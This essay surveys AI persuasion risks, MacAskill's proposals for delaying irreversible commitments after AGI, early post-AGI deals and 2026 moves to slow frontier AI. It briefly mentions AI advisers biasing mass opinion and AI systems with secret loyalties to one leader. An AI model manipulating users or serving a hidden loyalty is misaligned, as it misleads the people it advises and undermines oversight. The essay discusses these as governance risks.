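AI can already change what people believe and do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so its effects went beyond what people told researchers.

The experiments measured how persuasive AI can be, not whether an adviser would try to steer anyone. They also don't show that persuasion leads people to worse beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an older model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. But if AI can argue well for both true and false claims, being persuaded by an argument isn't good evidence that it is right.

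Even a small bias in AI advice could decide the outcome of a long reflection. Suppose 52% of voters would leave a group of planets empty, and an AI adviser persuades one in 20 of them to change sides. Support for leaving the planets empty falls to 49.4%, and the result reverses. The biases of many human advisers partly cancel out, but if billions of people consult the same model, its bias may move them all in the same direction. One of Dai's readers thinks moral progress has depended on large networks of people with different blind spots, and fears that a few AI systems producing similar ideas could come to dominate those networks.

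People might also refuse to listen to arguments, to protect themselves from manipulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if everyone knows AI can argue well for anything, many people will become more stubborn, and good arguments will become less persuasive. A long reflection could then fail even without manipulation, because too few people would change their minds.

MacAskill suggests that an independent agency could rate AI models on whether they help users form accurate beliefs and understand an issue, and penalise statements that are true but misleading. A long reflection could go further and randomly assign people to AI advisers from rival developers. If people's conclusions depended heavily on which adviser they had, that would be a reason not to act on them yet. Agreement across advisers would at least show that no single adviser was responsible for the conclusion.

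### Keeping choices open during the transition

MacAskill's proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* are meant to delay or weaken commitments that people might regret. He says nobody has examined them in depth, and he expects many to prove misguided.

One option is to make important new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end after, say, 20 years unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, also began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

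MacAskill would use temporary laws for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have. An intelligence explosion could fit two centuries of change into 20 years, so he suggests that a law could expire after computers have done a certain amount of work, rather than after a set number of years. This preserves choice only if people still have the power to say no when the law expires.

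Limits on seizing resources in space would prevent a different kind of permanent commitment. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. MacAskill suggests rules that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system.

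Such a clause might be easy to pass now, because hardly anyone in government expects settling other stars to matter soon. It would also come closest to the long reflection as MacAskill first described it, since it would postpone settling the stars and leave people free to do almost everything else. Yet he thinks the world probably won't choose to delay acquiring space resources on a large scale. His fallback is to improve how people divide those resources, so that they don't go to whoever arrives first.

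Preventing autocracy matters because a dictator could end the reflection for everyone else. MacAskill lists three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful AI. Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee it. These safeguards would keep it possible for people to disagree and change course, though they wouldn't improve anyone's values.

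Slowing the intelligence explosion would give people more time for each decision. If a century of progress took 30 years instead of ten, technology would move at about three times its normal speed instead of ten times. Governments could limit how many chips or power stations companies build each year, which is easier for rivals to check than changes to software. MacAskill thinks leaders might agree to this out of self-interest, because they could lose their positions if the economy doubled every six months. But some ways of slowing AI progress would make autocracy harder to prevent. A single AI project with a large lead could pause without being overtaken, but whoever ran it might end up ruling the world.

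MacAskill also proposed a global convention in a piece that Forethought published in January 2026. Experts would use benchmarks and economic indicators to judge when an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and host negotiations, which other countries could join if they verifiably paused too. Delegates would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources, digital minds and the protection of democracy. They would meet when the danger was obvious to more people and when AI could help them deliberate, but ideally before any country was strong enough to ignore the rest.

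A month is very short for this agenda. MacAskill hopes that most of the drafting would happen beforehand and that the delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time. He also admits that the United States might soon become powerful enough to ignore the treaties it had signed, although the negotiators could try to make them enforceable.

The convention would have to settle some questions to keep others open. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a decision-making process that left room for experiment.

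### Deals that cannot wait

Some agreements become impossible once people know more. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example in which the United States and China each expect an even chance of controlling either 10,000 units of future resources or only 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should much prefer the deal. But once one country is clearly going to win, it has little reason to share.

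Anyone who wants to postpone every lasting commitment faces a problem, because if the two countries wait until they have reflected on how to divide the future, one of them may already control it. An early deal could leave at least two societies with different values, which could then compare results and trade. But the deal might give nothing to animals, digital minds or people in other countries, and later generations might find it hard to renegotiate.

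Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends that parties to early deals should have to show that they understand what they are agreeing to, stake only a limited share of their future resources, and have a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. Two countries could, for example, agree now that neither will take more than half of the solar system, and postpone decisions about other stars. Such a deal would use their present uncertainty to prevent either country from dominating, without deciding how the galaxy should be used.

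### The 2026 attempts to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down in order to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

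The AI Futures Project went further with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a pause. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the pause would last a couple of years while the industry worked out how to develop AI safely, with strict measures to stop countries from cheating. Semafor's columnist thinks existing AI could support years of growth in the meantime, but says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics and self-interest.

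In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. Alberto Romero's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The companies were therefore more willing to slow down than the governments that would have to enforce a slowdown.

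On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling six weeks "substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped.

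| Proposal or action | Length of delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection | Ideally thousands of years | Work out what is valuable before irreversible steps |
| *Plan A* | A couple of years | Make AI development safer |
| MacAskill's convention | One month, or longer if needed | Negotiate treaties |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks for one model | Improve security and alignment |
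| Employees' letter | None yet | Develop the means to slow down later |

Filling 1,000 years would take about 8,700 six-week delays in a row, and postponing dangerous capabilities by that long would take well over 100,000 delays like Anthropic's. A longer delay may still be possible, since a treaty would work very differently from one company's decision. But nobody has yet achieved even the delay of a couple of years in *Plan A*, and the most recent agreement doesn't include a delay. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

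The purposes also differ, because Amodei's reason for going slowly will disappear once developers know how to control superintelligence, while Ord's will remain. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain this belief, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

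The tools that the employees asked for might nevertheless serve both purposes. If governments learn to track computing power and verify that nobody is secretly training a more powerful AI, they could use the same methods to enforce a longer delay. But governments would need a new reason to keep using these methods after the engineers had declared the technology safe, and so far nobody involved in these efforts has tried to give one.
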